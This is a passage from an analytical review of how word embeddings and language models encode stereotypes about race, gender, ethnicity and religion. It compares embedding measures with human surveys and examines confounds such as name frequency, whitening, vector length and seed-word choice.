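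In pilot runs, many workers did not know the names, so Swinger and colleagues began with a test of 36 names, three from each of the 12 groups. They kept only the workers who put more than half of the names in the right group. Only 37% passed, though far fewer would have passed by guessing.

For each set of words, Swinger and colleagues took the workers' most common answer. Workers had 8.1 groups to choose from on average, so guessing would agree with UBE about 12% of the time. The most common answer agreed with UBE 65% of the time:

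| Embedding | Significant associations | Agreement among the 12 strongest categories |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, web text | 160 | 80% |
| word2vec, Google News | 235 | 72% |
| GloVe, web text | 442 | 48% |

GloVe has the most significant associations and the lowest agreement. Its tasks were probably harder, since more significant associations mean more groups to choose from. Even so, the number of significant associations is a poor guide to how many stereotypes an embedding contains.

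"Agreement" is also a weaker condition than it sounds. When 18 workers choose among eight groups, a group can win with four votes if the other 14 split evenly among the other seven.

Swinger and colleagues asked workers about society's stereotypes rather than their own views, and paid a bonus for answers that matched those of most other workers. Both choices make sense for measuring shared beliefs, since people may know a stereotype without holding it or admitting to it. Swinger and colleagues rejected the simpler design of showing workers each association and asking whether it was a stereotype, because people can find a reason for almost anything after the fact, such as why the colour red suits a particular group. In the matching task, workers answered without knowing UBE's answer.

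Workers can often find the right answer without using any stereotype, which weakens the test. The money category had four groups and four sets of words, including "pesos", "shekels" and "rupees". Anyone who can tell that Miguel is a Spanish name and Yael a Hebrew one can match these from geography alone, and the bonus rewards such obvious answers. For "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", workers chose among eight groups, half of them mostly female, and most often picked the one with Janice and Mattie. "Chairwoman" rules out the male groups, and "homemaker" suggests older names.

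The 65% therefore shows that most of the strongest associations make sense to Americans who recognise the names, but not how many of them are stereotypes. Results for each category would help, because agreement on "cab driver" would be much stronger evidence of a stereotype than agreement on "rubles". The test also can't reveal stereotypes that UBE missed, since workers saw only the words UBE had chosen.

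### Placing a word between two poles

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, chose the words first and then compared people's ratings with several embeddings. They asked 398 Mechanical Turk respondents in the United States to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales, which ran from white to African American, from feminine to masculine, and from working class to upper class. The items were 11 occupations, 10 pieces of clothing, nine sports, eight first names, and seven each of foods, vehicles and kinds of music. Only 6.5% of the respondents were African American, so Kozlowski and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population by race, sex and education.

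To get matching scales from an embedding, they used pairs of opposites. For race there were seven pairs, including "black" and "white", "African" and "European", and "Afro" and "Anglo". With every vector scaled to length 1, they subtracted the second word of each pair from the first and averaged the differences:

$$\vec d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p_1,p_2)\in P}\left(\vec p_1-\vec p_2\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, and $\vec d$ is what Kozlowski and colleagues call a cultural dimension. A word's projection on this dimension is the cosine between the word's vector and $\vec d$.

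An invented example with two pairs shows why this works:

| First word | Vector | Second word | Vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.8, 0.6) | White | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| African | (0.6, 0.8) | European | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) |

The average difference is (1.4, 0). All four words have a large second entry, perhaps because they all describe groups of people, and the subtraction removes that entry. If "basketball" has the vector (0.28, 0.96), its projection onto the direction of the average difference is 0.28, which is on the Black side. If "hockey" has the vector (−0.28, 0.96), its projection is −0.28.

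A word's projection is its WEAT association score divided by the length of $\vec d$. The average cosine of "basketball" is 0.868 with "Black" and "African" and 0.476 with "White" and "European", so its score is 0.392. Dividing by the length of $\vec d$, 1.4, gives 0.28 again. Because the divisor is the same for every word, the two measures have the same correlation with a survey.

These are the correlations between the projections and the average ratings:

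| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google Books 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GloVe, web text | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Gender fits well in all three embeddings, but the fit for race depends heavily on the embedding. The squared correlations for race are 0.07, 0.56 and 0.19. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that race fits poorly in the books corpus partly because the corpus includes many technical reports and scientific publications. They had also converted it to lower case, which left five race pairs instead of seven and merged "Black" with the word for the colour. They considered the result poor enough to leave race out of their history of the twentieth century.

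### What produces the race correlation

The 0.75 for Google News is weaker evidence than it seems that the embedding reflects beliefs about race, because the 59 items include names such as Jamal, Tyrone, Molly and Connor. Rating Jamal as an African American name requires only knowledge of who has the name, not a stereotype about what Black people do.

Kozlowski and colleagues also report results for each kind of item. They took every pair of items whose average ratings differed significantly and counted how often the order in the embedding matched the order in the respondents' ratings. Guessing would give 50%. The table combines these figures with the average ratings in the *Geometry of Culture* repository on GitHub. "Share of spread" is each kind's share of the total squared deviation from the overall average race rating, rounded to a whole number.

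| Kind of item | Race ratings | Share of spread | Race pairs in the right order | Gender pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 21–87 | 46% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Music | 18–84 | 27% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Sports | 19–81 | 21% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Occupations | 33–51 | 3% | 51.5% | 93.6% |
| Vehicles | 33–44 | 2% | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| Foods | 33–50 | 1% | 68.8% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 38–49 | 1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |

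First names account for almost half of the spread in the race ratings. An embedding could place the eight names exactly where respondents did, give the other 51 items the same average score, and still reach a correlation of 0.68. If it also matched respondents exactly on music and sports, and gave the remaining items the same average score, the correlation would be 0.97. The overall correlation is therefore almost no help in judging how well an embedding matches respondents' beliefs about jobs or food.

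For occupations, 51.5% is 17 of 33 pairs. On this evidence, the Google News embedding is no guide to which jobs Americans think of as Black or white, though it almost always matches the gender they associate with the same jobs.

One reason is that respondents associated these jobs only weakly with race. They rated "hairdresser" the most African American, at 51, and "banker", "scientist" and "engineer" the most white, at about 33. On the gender scale, the same 11 jobs ranged from 18 for "nanny" to 81 for "carpenter". A list that included "rapper" or "cotton picker" would presumably have given a better result for race, but it would have been a less useful test of ordinary jobs.

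The sports result is more encouraging. Respondents rated basketball at 81 and boxing at 65, compared with 21 for golf and 19 for hockey. The embedding matched their ratings on 90% of the pairs. But most professional basketball players in the United States are Black and most hockey players are white, so the match could come from shared beliefs, who plays, or both.

"Beer" is one of the few of these items among UBE's strongest results, where it appears near Keith and Stan. Respondents rated it 77 on the gender scale, toward masculine, and 46 on the race scale, close to the middle. This supports interpreting the link as one about men rather than white people. The survey did not include tortillas, fried chicken, American football or cricket, and its only scale for race or ethnicity ran between Black and white. It therefore can't be used to check links such as Miguel with "translator" or Rohan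 with "shopkeeper".

### Why race does worse than gender

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, collected beliefs about kinds of people rather than objects. They asked 247 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 57 "identities", including "judge", "nurse", "thug", "mother" and "Republican", on 17 dimensions. These dimensions included age, gender, how good or bad and how powerful or powerless each identity seemed, and its links to institutions such as medicine and the law. About 15 people rated each identity.

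The question about race measured what people believe the base rates to be. Respondents estimated what percentage of nurses, for example, were White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern and Black. On average, they guessed that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs were Black, the two highest figures for any identity.

Joseph and Morgan then tried to recover the survey answers from 12 public embeddings, using several sets of seed words and the scoring methods of Garg, Kozlowski, Swinger and others. The average correlation was 0.32 across all the combinations and three older surveys. A poor choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, while the scoring formula made little difference. The correlation depended most on which belief they were measuring. Embeddings captured links to institutions best, and gender was the only visible trait (of age, gender and race) that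 they captured well.

Their main explanation is that embeddings capture a dimension better when its average survey ratings are more spread out. Across the 17 dimensions, the variance of those averages had a correlation of 0.91 with how well embeddings captured the dimension. Kozlowski and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in a survey from the 1950s, in which 30 students rated several hundred words on 20 scales. The correlations between these ratings and an embedding trained on 1950s books were above 0.60 for scales such as kind–cruel and good–bad, and lower for rounded–angular, where most words were rated near the middle.

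Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that an embedding reflects people's ratings with random errors of about 10 points, whatever the subject. The expected correlation is then

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+10^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, $s$ for race is about 32 among first names and 5.5 among occupations. The formula gives 0.95 for the names and 0.48 for the occupations, although the embedding is equally accurate about both. A low correlation can mean that people hardly distinguish between the items, rather than that the embedding has them wrong.

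The choice of identities also favoured gender. Joseph and Morgan dropped the gender question for "man", "woman" and four similar words because pilot respondents found it confusing, but they kept it for "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "son" and "daughter". These six are male or female by definition, so they spread the ratings out and are easy for an embedding to get right. For race, they dropped the question for "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian" and the other labels that would have had the same effect. They acknowledge that a list of identities with strong racial associations but without strong gender associations might reverse the result.

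Embeddings capture racial associations well when those associations differ sharply between items in people's minds, as with rap and opera, but badly when the differences are slight, as seems to be the case for most ordinary jobs.

Joseph and Morgan found the same thing for single beliefs. For each identity and dimension, they counted how many other identities the embedding ranked on the same side of it as the survey did, leaving out those whose survey ratings were too close to separate. On average, 74.9% matched. The figure approached 100% for extreme beliefs and was much less predictable for moderate ones. On the scale for Blackness, the embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did much worse with "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain the difference.

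The 74.9% is somewhat inflated because it is based on whichever method agreed best with the survey on each dimension. Researchers studying the 1910s, or a group that nobody has surveyed, can't choose a method that way.

The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. The surveys support this for gender. For race, Joseph and Morgan's narrower advice to rely only on the most extreme results seems safer. UBE reports only extreme results, which is a point in its favour. But only a survey can show whether a result that is extreme in the embedding is also extreme in people's minds.

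Joseph and Morgan's survey could also supply the ratings of jobs by ethnicity that Garg and colleagues lacked. It covers more than a dozen jobs, including nurse, dentist and banker, and the data are public. The estimates are rough, since each job has 15 answers, but they would be enough for a first attempt.

### What Princeton students believed about Chinese people

Garg and colleagues had one source on ethnic stereotypes, a series of surveys of Princeton undergraduates published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Students picked the traits they thought typical of ten national and ethnic groups from a list that included "industrious", "superstitious" and "nationalistic". Each trait's score is the percentage of students who picked it. Garg and colleagues used only the answers about Chinese people, because Chinese surnames are distinctive and common enough in the historical text.

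They compared each score with how close the adjective was to Chinese surnames, relative to White ones, in an embedding of books and other text from the same decade. The $r^2$ was 0.146 ($p$ = 0.023), a correlation of about 0.38. They also compared the change in how many students chose each trait between 1933 and 1969 with the change in its adjective's relative closeness to Chinese surnames. The $r^2$ was 0.472 ($p$ = 0.014), a correlation of about 0.69.

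The second result is more interesting because anything that stays constant, such as a second meaning of an adjective, doesn't affect a comparison over time. But an $r^2$ of 0.472 with that $p$-value implies only about 12 adjectives, so two or three unusual ones could change the result. The students were also a narrow segment of the country's population, and the books may describe people in China as often as Chinese Americans.

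Joseph and Morgan cite Garg and colleagues as finding correlations of .65 for beliefs about gender and .15 for beliefs about ethnicity. Those figures appear to be $r^2$ values, which were 0.655 and 0.146. The correlations were about 0.81 and 0.38, so both were stronger than the citation suggests.

More importantly, the two numbers come from very different tests. The gender test compares crowd ratings of occupations with the Google News embedding, while the ethnicity test compares personality traits with embeddings of historical text. Garg and colleagues also ran a gender test much closer to the ethnicity one, using 230 adjectives that people had rated as typical of men or women in 1977 and 1990. The weaker of its two fits had an $r^2$ of only 0.095, below the 0.146 for Chinese people. The large advantage for gender therefore seems to disappear when both tests concern personality traits, and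 embeddings may simply be unusually good at capturing which jobs people associate with men or women.

### Beliefs and attitudes

All these surveys measure what people associate with a group. Other research measures how much people like something, which bears on prejudice. Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, compared embeddings with the attitudes of about 100,000 English speakers towards 55 topics. They measured each attitude explicitly, by asking people, and implicitly, with indirect tests like the IAT.

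Embeddings of present-day English were strongly related to implicit attitudes but not to explicit ones. The link with implicit attitudes also held in English books from the past 200 years and in most of the 53 other languages examined. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) combined embeddings with standard psychological data and predicted implicit attitudes more accurately than people's explicit attitudes did.

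This seems to contradict Kozlowski and colleagues, whose respondents answered openly and still agreed with the embeddings. The likely explanation is that they answered a different question. Someone can say that hockey is a white sport, or that other people link a name with a job, without revealing a personal preference. When people report their own attitudes, they may leave out what they'd rather not admit, or they may sincerely disagree with associations they have read thousands of times.

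Psychologists disagree about whether implicit tests measure hidden attitudes or only familiarity with a culture's associations. The link with 200-year-old books fits the familiarity explanation fairly well, since nobody now alive wrote them, but people may instead have inherited the attitudes along with the language. Either way, an embedding that puts a group near unpleasant words is weak evidence of what people would say they think of that group.

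### Comparisons with language models

Newer comparisons mostly use large language models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applies the method of opposite pairs to the vectors inside such models, with ten pairs for each scale, and compares the projections with human ratings on 28 scales. In the review *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (also one of the three researchers behind the 59-item survey) conclude that language models capture the structure of stereotypes well, partly because they learn averages over a lot of human text. The same averaging makes the models worse at reproducing differences between individuals. Static embeddings should share this limit, since they give each word a single vector that combines every writer's usage.

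Language models' word associations can contain the same kinds of stereotypes as people's but differ in strength. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compares word association networks from people and from three language models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku. The test activates a gendered word in a network and measures how much of the activation reaches stereotypically male or female adjectives. All four networks contained gender stereotypes, but the human network had the strongest. Its stereotypes about women and men were almost equally strong. Stereotypes about women were stronger in the Mistral and Haiku networks, while stereotypes about men were stronger in the Llama 3 network.

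## How much of a measured association comes from the method?

Part of the association a WEAT measures can come from the geometry of embeddings or the researcher's choice of words, rather than from anything people wrote about a group. Most research on these errors uses pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, so it applies directly to measurements of prejudice and only by extension to links between names and jobs or foods.

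### Uneven spread

Cosine similarity weights every direction in an embedding equally. But word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the few most variable directions dominate the cosine. Two words can then seem similar because they agree in one of those directions, even if they differ in all the less variable ones.

In an invented two-dimensional embedding with an average vector of zero, the vectors typically vary by 4 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. A name at (−4, 1) and the word "agony" at (−4, −1) have a cosine of 15/17, or about 0.88. Whitening divides each coordinate by the typical spread in its direction, which moves the two words to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and lowers their cosine to 0.

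Ono and colleagues did this to real embeddings before running WEATs on them. They replaced each vector $x$ with

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a large sample of vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread and which entries vary together. Afterwards the spread is the same in every direction. Many transformations achieve this, and the one used here, ZCA whitening, moves the vectors as little as possible.

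Ten standard WEATs on seven models gave 70 results. After whitening, 12 of them were no longer significant and 10 became significant, so 31% changed in significance. Most of the changes were in contextual models. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997 before whitening, so most vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The average was 0.06 in the Google News embedding and 0.19 in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire. Of the 20 results for these two static embeddings, 4 changed in significance.

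Three of the ten tests concern race and three concern gender. An asterisk marks results that are not significant:

| Test | GloVe, before | GloVe, after | Google News, before | Google News, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and pleasantness, 32 names per group | 0.95 | 0.24* | 0.67 | 0.22* |
| Race and pleasantness, 16 names, long word list | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Race and pleasantness, 16 names, short word list | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
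| Male and female names, career and family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09* |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59* |

The link between male names and careers hardly changes, while every race result shrinks by at least a third. In the race test with the most names, the effect shrinks by about three quarters in GloVe and two thirds in Google News.

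The two race tests that stay significant may be the same test. Their effect sizes match to two decimals in both embeddings, before and after whitening, although one test should use 25 pleasant words and the other 8. Caliskan and colleagues got different effects from the two lists, 1.50 and 1.28. The runs on static embeddings most likely used the same list twice.

The whitened figures aren't obviously the right ones either. Ono and colleagues tested whether whitening brings cosines closer to people's ratings of how similar words or sentences are. In GloVe it did on all three benchmarks, and on one of them the correlation with the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.59. In Google News it made two benchmarks slightly worse and one slightly better, so for that embedding the whitened figure is better treated as a second estimate than as a correction. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

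They also don't explain why the race tests lost so much. Word frequency is one possible explanation. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) cites earlier work that found information about frequency in the two directions in which word2vec and GloVe embeddings vary most. If so, whitening weakens any similarity between two words that comes from their being equally rare.

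### Rare names

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name can therefore end up closer to "agony" than to "joy" even if nobody has written anything unkind about people with that name.

This may be why a WEAT seemed able to detect racism in American cities. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a million tweets from all the areas together, then trained it further for each area separately on 500,000 tweets from that area. They ran the WEAT for Black and white names and pleasantness on each resulting embedding. A higher score means Black names are closer to unpleasant words.

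They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus in the same areas. The table gives standardised coefficients, which in the first row are ordinary correlations. Each other row holds something else constant. "Demographics" includes poverty, education, population and region, and "name share" is Black names as a percentage of all the test's names in an area's tweets.

| Held constant | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
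|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Demographics | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Name share | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All the figures in the first two rows are significant, and none in the last row is. The minus signs mean that places with more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores. This makes sense if the score measures how rare Black names are, since they are rare wherever few Black people live, but not if it measures hostility in the local language. The Black share of the population accounted for more than half of the variation in name share.

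van Loon and colleagues conclude that the WEAT was only a noisy measure of the rarity of Black names. That is a little too strong. For segregation, the coefficient is −0.12 whether they hold demographics or name share constant, so what changed was the certainty of the estimate and not its size. A coefficient of 0.10 for explicit bias that fails a significance test isn't evidence of zero either. The study also explains differences *between* areas. It does not show how much of the WEAT score in a single embedding comes from frequency, and the effect could be weaker in an embedding like Google News, where even rare names have far more text behind them.

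Wolfe and Caliskan looked at differences between names inside one model, BERT. In a reconstruction of part of its training text, the median white man's name appeared 28,455 times in Wikipedia and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. Among names of racial minorities, the rarer ones were closer to unpleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. (Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a different result from the paper, on how much the models transform rare names, because of a programming error.)

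BERT is a contextual model, so this is only indirect evidence about static embeddings. The correlation could also arise because the rarest names are the most distinctively Black or Hispanic, and any prejudice in the text attaches most strongly to those names. Comparing Black and white names of equal frequency would help to separate the effect of frequency from that of prejudice.

For jobs and foods, the frequency effect predicts that unusual names will lie closer to unusual words. That could help explain why a group of rare names lies closer to "leftarm spinner" than to "batsman". But it can't explain why Rohan is near "leftarm spinner" and Yareli near "tequila" rather than the reverse. The more specific an association is to a culture, the less of it frequency can explain. Frequency can explain more of an association with pleasantness, because the pleasant words as a set can differ in frequency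 from the unpleasant ones.

### Vector length and effect size

Word frequency can also affect the measured association because cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and common words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose the vector for "door" has length 2 and a dot product of 3 with both "masculine" and "feminine". By the argument that ties dot products to PMI, "door" is then equally associated with both words in the corpus. But if the vector for "masculine" has length 3 and the one for "feminine" has length 5, the cosines are 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5 and 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3, so a WEAT would score "door" as male.

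Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that this happens whenever the two attribute words differ in frequency. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the corpus statistics exactly, which real vectors do only approximately. They think the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words, foods, and occupations have no such natural balance.

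They also prove that with a single target word on each side, the effect size $d$ is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the two words' scores, because the standard deviation of the scores is half that gap. In one of their examples, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". Both results have an effect size of 2 and a reported $p$-value of 0.

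Those $p$-values result from how the test counted splits. Two target words can be split only two ways, and the test counted only splits that scored higher than the real one. If it had also counted the real split, as in the example with Kamal and Keith, $p$ would be 1/2. The example is a good reason to distrust effect sizes from very short lists, but it doesn't show that anyone can get any result they want from a WEAT with 32 names on each side.

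As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

$$\beta(\vec w;\vec b)=\vec w\cdot\vec b$$

Here $\vec b$ is the main direction of the differences between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman", and the formula does not divide by the length of $\vec w$. An advantage of RIPA is that researchers can calculate the value the corpus counts predict and compare it with the value in the embedding. On average, word2vec did not make most words more gendered than they were in the corpus, but it did make stereotyped words such as "nurse" more gendered. Training can therefore exaggerate an association that is in the text, at least for gender, the only case tested.

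### The choice of words

Every WEAT depends on seed words, which stand for a group or a concept. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 sets of seed words from 18 influential papers. They found that 7 of the papers had reused sets from earlier work, often without anyone checking whether the words suited the new text.

Some of the word sets make it hard to tell a fact about hardship from a negative attitude. One list of unpleasant words includes "jail", "poverty", "divorce" and "cancer". A newspaper that reports sympathetically on poverty among Black Americans would bring Black names closer to this list, and so would a newspaper that disparages them. This problem affects every pleasantness result for race that relies on such words.

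Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well an embedding can tell two sets of seed words apart. They drew a line from the average of one set to the average of the other, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and took the difference between the two sets' average ranks. On their scale, 1 means far apart and 0 means no separation. These are results from an embedding of Wikipedia articles:

| Seed sets | Separation |
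|---|---|
| Career words and family words | 0.93 |
| Labels for Asian and for white people | 0.91 |
| Female words and male words | 0.91 |
| Asian surnames and Chinese surnames | 0.11 |
| Black surnames and White surnames | 0.05 |

"Harris" and "Robinson" are on both lists in the last row. The figure supports Garg and colleagues' decision to leave Black Americans out of their surname study, because a comparison based on those lists would have measured almost nothing.

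Even word lists that clearly stand for the same group can give different results. Antoniak and Mimno took several published lists of words for women and measured their closeness to unpleasant words in embeddings of book reviews. The lists gave similar results for romance novels, but results for history and biography varied widely. Two researchers using different lists could therefore have reached different conclusions about which genre's reviews associate women more strongly with unpleasant words. The Google News embedding showed similar variation.

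Longer lists can also shrink an effect. When Sutton and colleagues repeated a test with a larger set of names, male and female names were much less separated than earlier results suggested. A few carefully chosen names may be more typical of their group than most names are.

### Short lists and false confidence

Even if the association scores for two groups of eight names are drawn from the same bell curve, so that the groups have no real difference, the effect size will be 0.8 or more in one direction or the other more than one time in ten. With 32 names in each group, that happens about once in a thousand times. A "large" effect from a short list may therefore be due to chance, which is why the $p$-value matters.

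The permutation test behind the $p$-value shuffles the names between the groups but leaves the attribute words unchanged. A small $p$-value is therefore a reason to expect a similar result from other names of the same kind with the same attribute words, but not with different attribute words, such as another list of foods.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to averaging before testing because averages hide how much the individual cosines vary. For example, cosines of 0.21 and 0.19 have the same average as cosines of 0.60 and −0.20. They instead fit a Bayesian model to the individual word pairs. For each group word, the model estimates the average distance to four kinds of attribute words: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, ordinary words about people, and unrelated words such as "ballpark".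 It gives a range of plausible values for each average.

Their race list includes jobs, which is unusual in this line of research. It pairs white people with "manager" and "farmer", Asian people with "doctor", "engineer" and "laborer", and Black people with "musician" and "criminal", among others. In Google News and GloVe, words for a race were not systematically closer to that race's stereotypes than to those of other races. The same was true of religion. The plausible ranges were wide, and individual group words showed noticeable differences only for gender.

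This is weaker evidence against ethnic associations than it seems, because some of the group words don't name people. The race list includes "africa" and "europe", and the religion list includes "quran" and "torah". Even prejudiced people would rarely call a continent homeless or a book dirty. In the religion data, the cosine between "quran" and "dirty" is −0.12, while the one between "muslim" and "uneducated" is 0.48. For "muslim" on its own, the nearest attributes did tend to be the stereotypes of Muslims. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make a good case that such short and mixed lists can't establish a general pattern, but they don't show that there is no pattern.

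### Associations that survive

Varying all the choices at once is one way to find out which results depend on a particular choice. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, did this for seven public embeddings made with word2vec, GloVe and fastText from news, Wikipedia, Twitter and web text. The main word list had 3,623 positive and negative words, compared with 50 pleasant and unpleasant words in the usual WEAT lists, and 16 other lists served as a check. Like Kozlowski and colleagues, Rozado used pairs of opposites to draw a line between two groups, such as men and women, and tested whether positive words fell towards one end.

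In most of the embeddings, words for women were closer to positive words than words for men were, the reverse of what most readers of this literature would expect. Male and female first names were about equally close to positive words in five of the seven. This is compatible with the findings on careers, because "programmer" and "engineer" are closer to men, but so are "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". A researcher will therefore find a bias in favour of men by testing only prestigious jobs, or against them by testing only crimes. With the 50 WEAT words, the gender difference disappeared.

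For ethnicity, names and labels gave different results. First names popular among African Americans were closer to negative words in most of the embeddings, and the other word lists gave the same result. Labels for African Americans looked neutral with the main word list and very slightly negative with most of the others. Labels for Hispanic and Asian people had weak or inconsistent associations. Words for Muslims were consistently closer to negative words than words for Christians.

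The pattern of results was similar across embeddings (average correlation 0.77) and across word lists (0.84). Removing three quarters of the names at random made little difference to the comparison between African American and white names.

So the negative association of Black names does not depend on one corpus, one algorithm or one list, but it could still be partly an effect of how often the names appear. Wolfe and Caliskan found that, in all four corpora they examined, Black women's names were much rarer than white women's and Black men's names were rarer than white men's. If that is generally true, the same error would recur in all seven of Rozado's embeddings, so their agreement would not rule it out. Removing names at random would not help either, because the remaining names would be just as rare.

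Garg and colleagues made similar checks on their results for jobs. They tried other ways of scoring an occupation, other corpora and another training algorithm, and they recalculated the fits on random subsets of the occupations. With only professional jobs, such as nurse and judge, the $r^2$ between the embedding and women's share of the workforce was 0.595, close to the 0.499 for the full list. The relationship persisted in every check, but it was much weaker in the preprint's two GloVe embeddings. The checks with other corpora, another algorithm and professional jobs all concerned women, so they don't directly support the much weaker fits for Hispanic and Asian workers.

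Associations between gender and jobs have therefore passed more of these tests than any ethnic association has. The best-tested ethnic association is between Black names and unpleasantness, and its size is in serious doubt.

### Lists of three words

UBE's lists avoid some of these problems. Each of its name groups in Google News contains more than a hundred names, so a few odd ones have little influence. Nobody chooses the foods or jobs by hand, and the rotation test allows for the luck of picking the best words out of hundreds.

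The results of Swinger and colleagues also include two partial tests of robustness. A largely Hispanic group appeared in all three of their embeddings, but the Israeli group did not. Their run with surnames was in effect a test of different seed words. In that run, the crime associations were less robust than the food and currency associations, because some crime words moved to groups with few Black members.

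Nobody seems to have tested UBE's lists for uneven spread, name frequency or vector length. UBE measures each group against the average group and each word against an average of other words, which cancels out anything that all the vectors have in common, but not uneven spread. The rotation test cannot detect these faults, because rotating the names breaks every alignment between names and words, including one between rare names and rare words. An association due entirely to frequency would therefore stand out from the rotated versions and count as significant.

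Another weakness of a three-word list is that small differences decide which words are on it. If "saffron" and "mango" are really about equally close to a group, UBE reports whichever scored slightly higher in that one training run. The listed words' scores are also likely to be a little too high, because a word is more likely to make the list if error raised its score. The rotation test accounts for this in its $p$-value, but it doesn't correct the scores or the order of the words. Wolfe and Caliskan cite research showing that word frequency affects how stable a word's nearest neighbours are from one embedding to another, which is a particular concern for terms as unusual as "dayers".

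For the same reason, Garg and colleagues warn against focusing on the rank of individual words. In their historical embeddings, "hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had fallen below the top hundred by 1990. Yet in the Google News embeddings, it is still closer to women than "emotional" is.

It is therefore safer to interpret a list by its theme than by its exact words. "Saffron, halal, sweets" is good evidence that the names appear in text about South Asian and Muslim life, and it would still be if one of the words changed. "Translator, interpreter, smuggler" is harder to summarise because just one word, "smuggler", is offensive, and UBE's significance test covers only the average of the three.

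Two of the missing tests would take little work. The Google News vectors and Ono and colleagues' whitening code are both public, so a researcher could whiten the vectors, run UBE again and see which words remain. Repeating the run with name groups matched for frequency would show whether "aggravated robbery" stays near Dashaun and Jamell when the names in the other groups are equally rare.

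## What has been found for religion, caste and region, and in other languages?

Most of the associations described so far involve American names in English text. Studies of other groups and languages more often use labels, such as "Muslim" or "Dalit", and usually look for negative associations rather than foods or sports. The clearest evidence on jobs comes from India, where researchers have tested whether caste names lie near words for particular occupations.

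### Islam and Christianity

Garg and colleagues trained a separate GloVe embedding on each year of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005. They compared how close words for Islam and words for Christianity were to words such as "terror", "bomb" and "violence". The words for Islam were closer throughout the period, and the association grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

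News coverage is enough to explain the timing of the association. As with crime reports, the association follows how much newspapers write about attacks, not how common violence is among Muslims.

The word lists probably account for part of the gap in any single year. The words for Islam include "emir", "sultan", "ayatollah", "sunni" and "shiite", which are titles and factions that often appear in reports of foreign wars. The words for Christianity are more about doctrine, such as "baptism", "resurrection", "salvation" and "trinity", though they also include some linked to violence, since "catholic" and "protestant" would have appeared in stories about bombings in Northern Ireland. The lists were the same every year, so they can't explain the increases.

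Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, used the same two lists without choosing any attribute words. They trained word2vec on 8.7 million comments from 2008 and 2009 in r/atheism, a discussion forum on the website Reddit. Their method averages the vectors for each religion's words into $\vec c_1$ and $\vec c_2$, then scores every adjective in the forum's vocabulary:

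$$\mathrm{Bias}(w)=\cos(\vec w,\vec c_1)-\cos(\vec w,\vec c_2)$$

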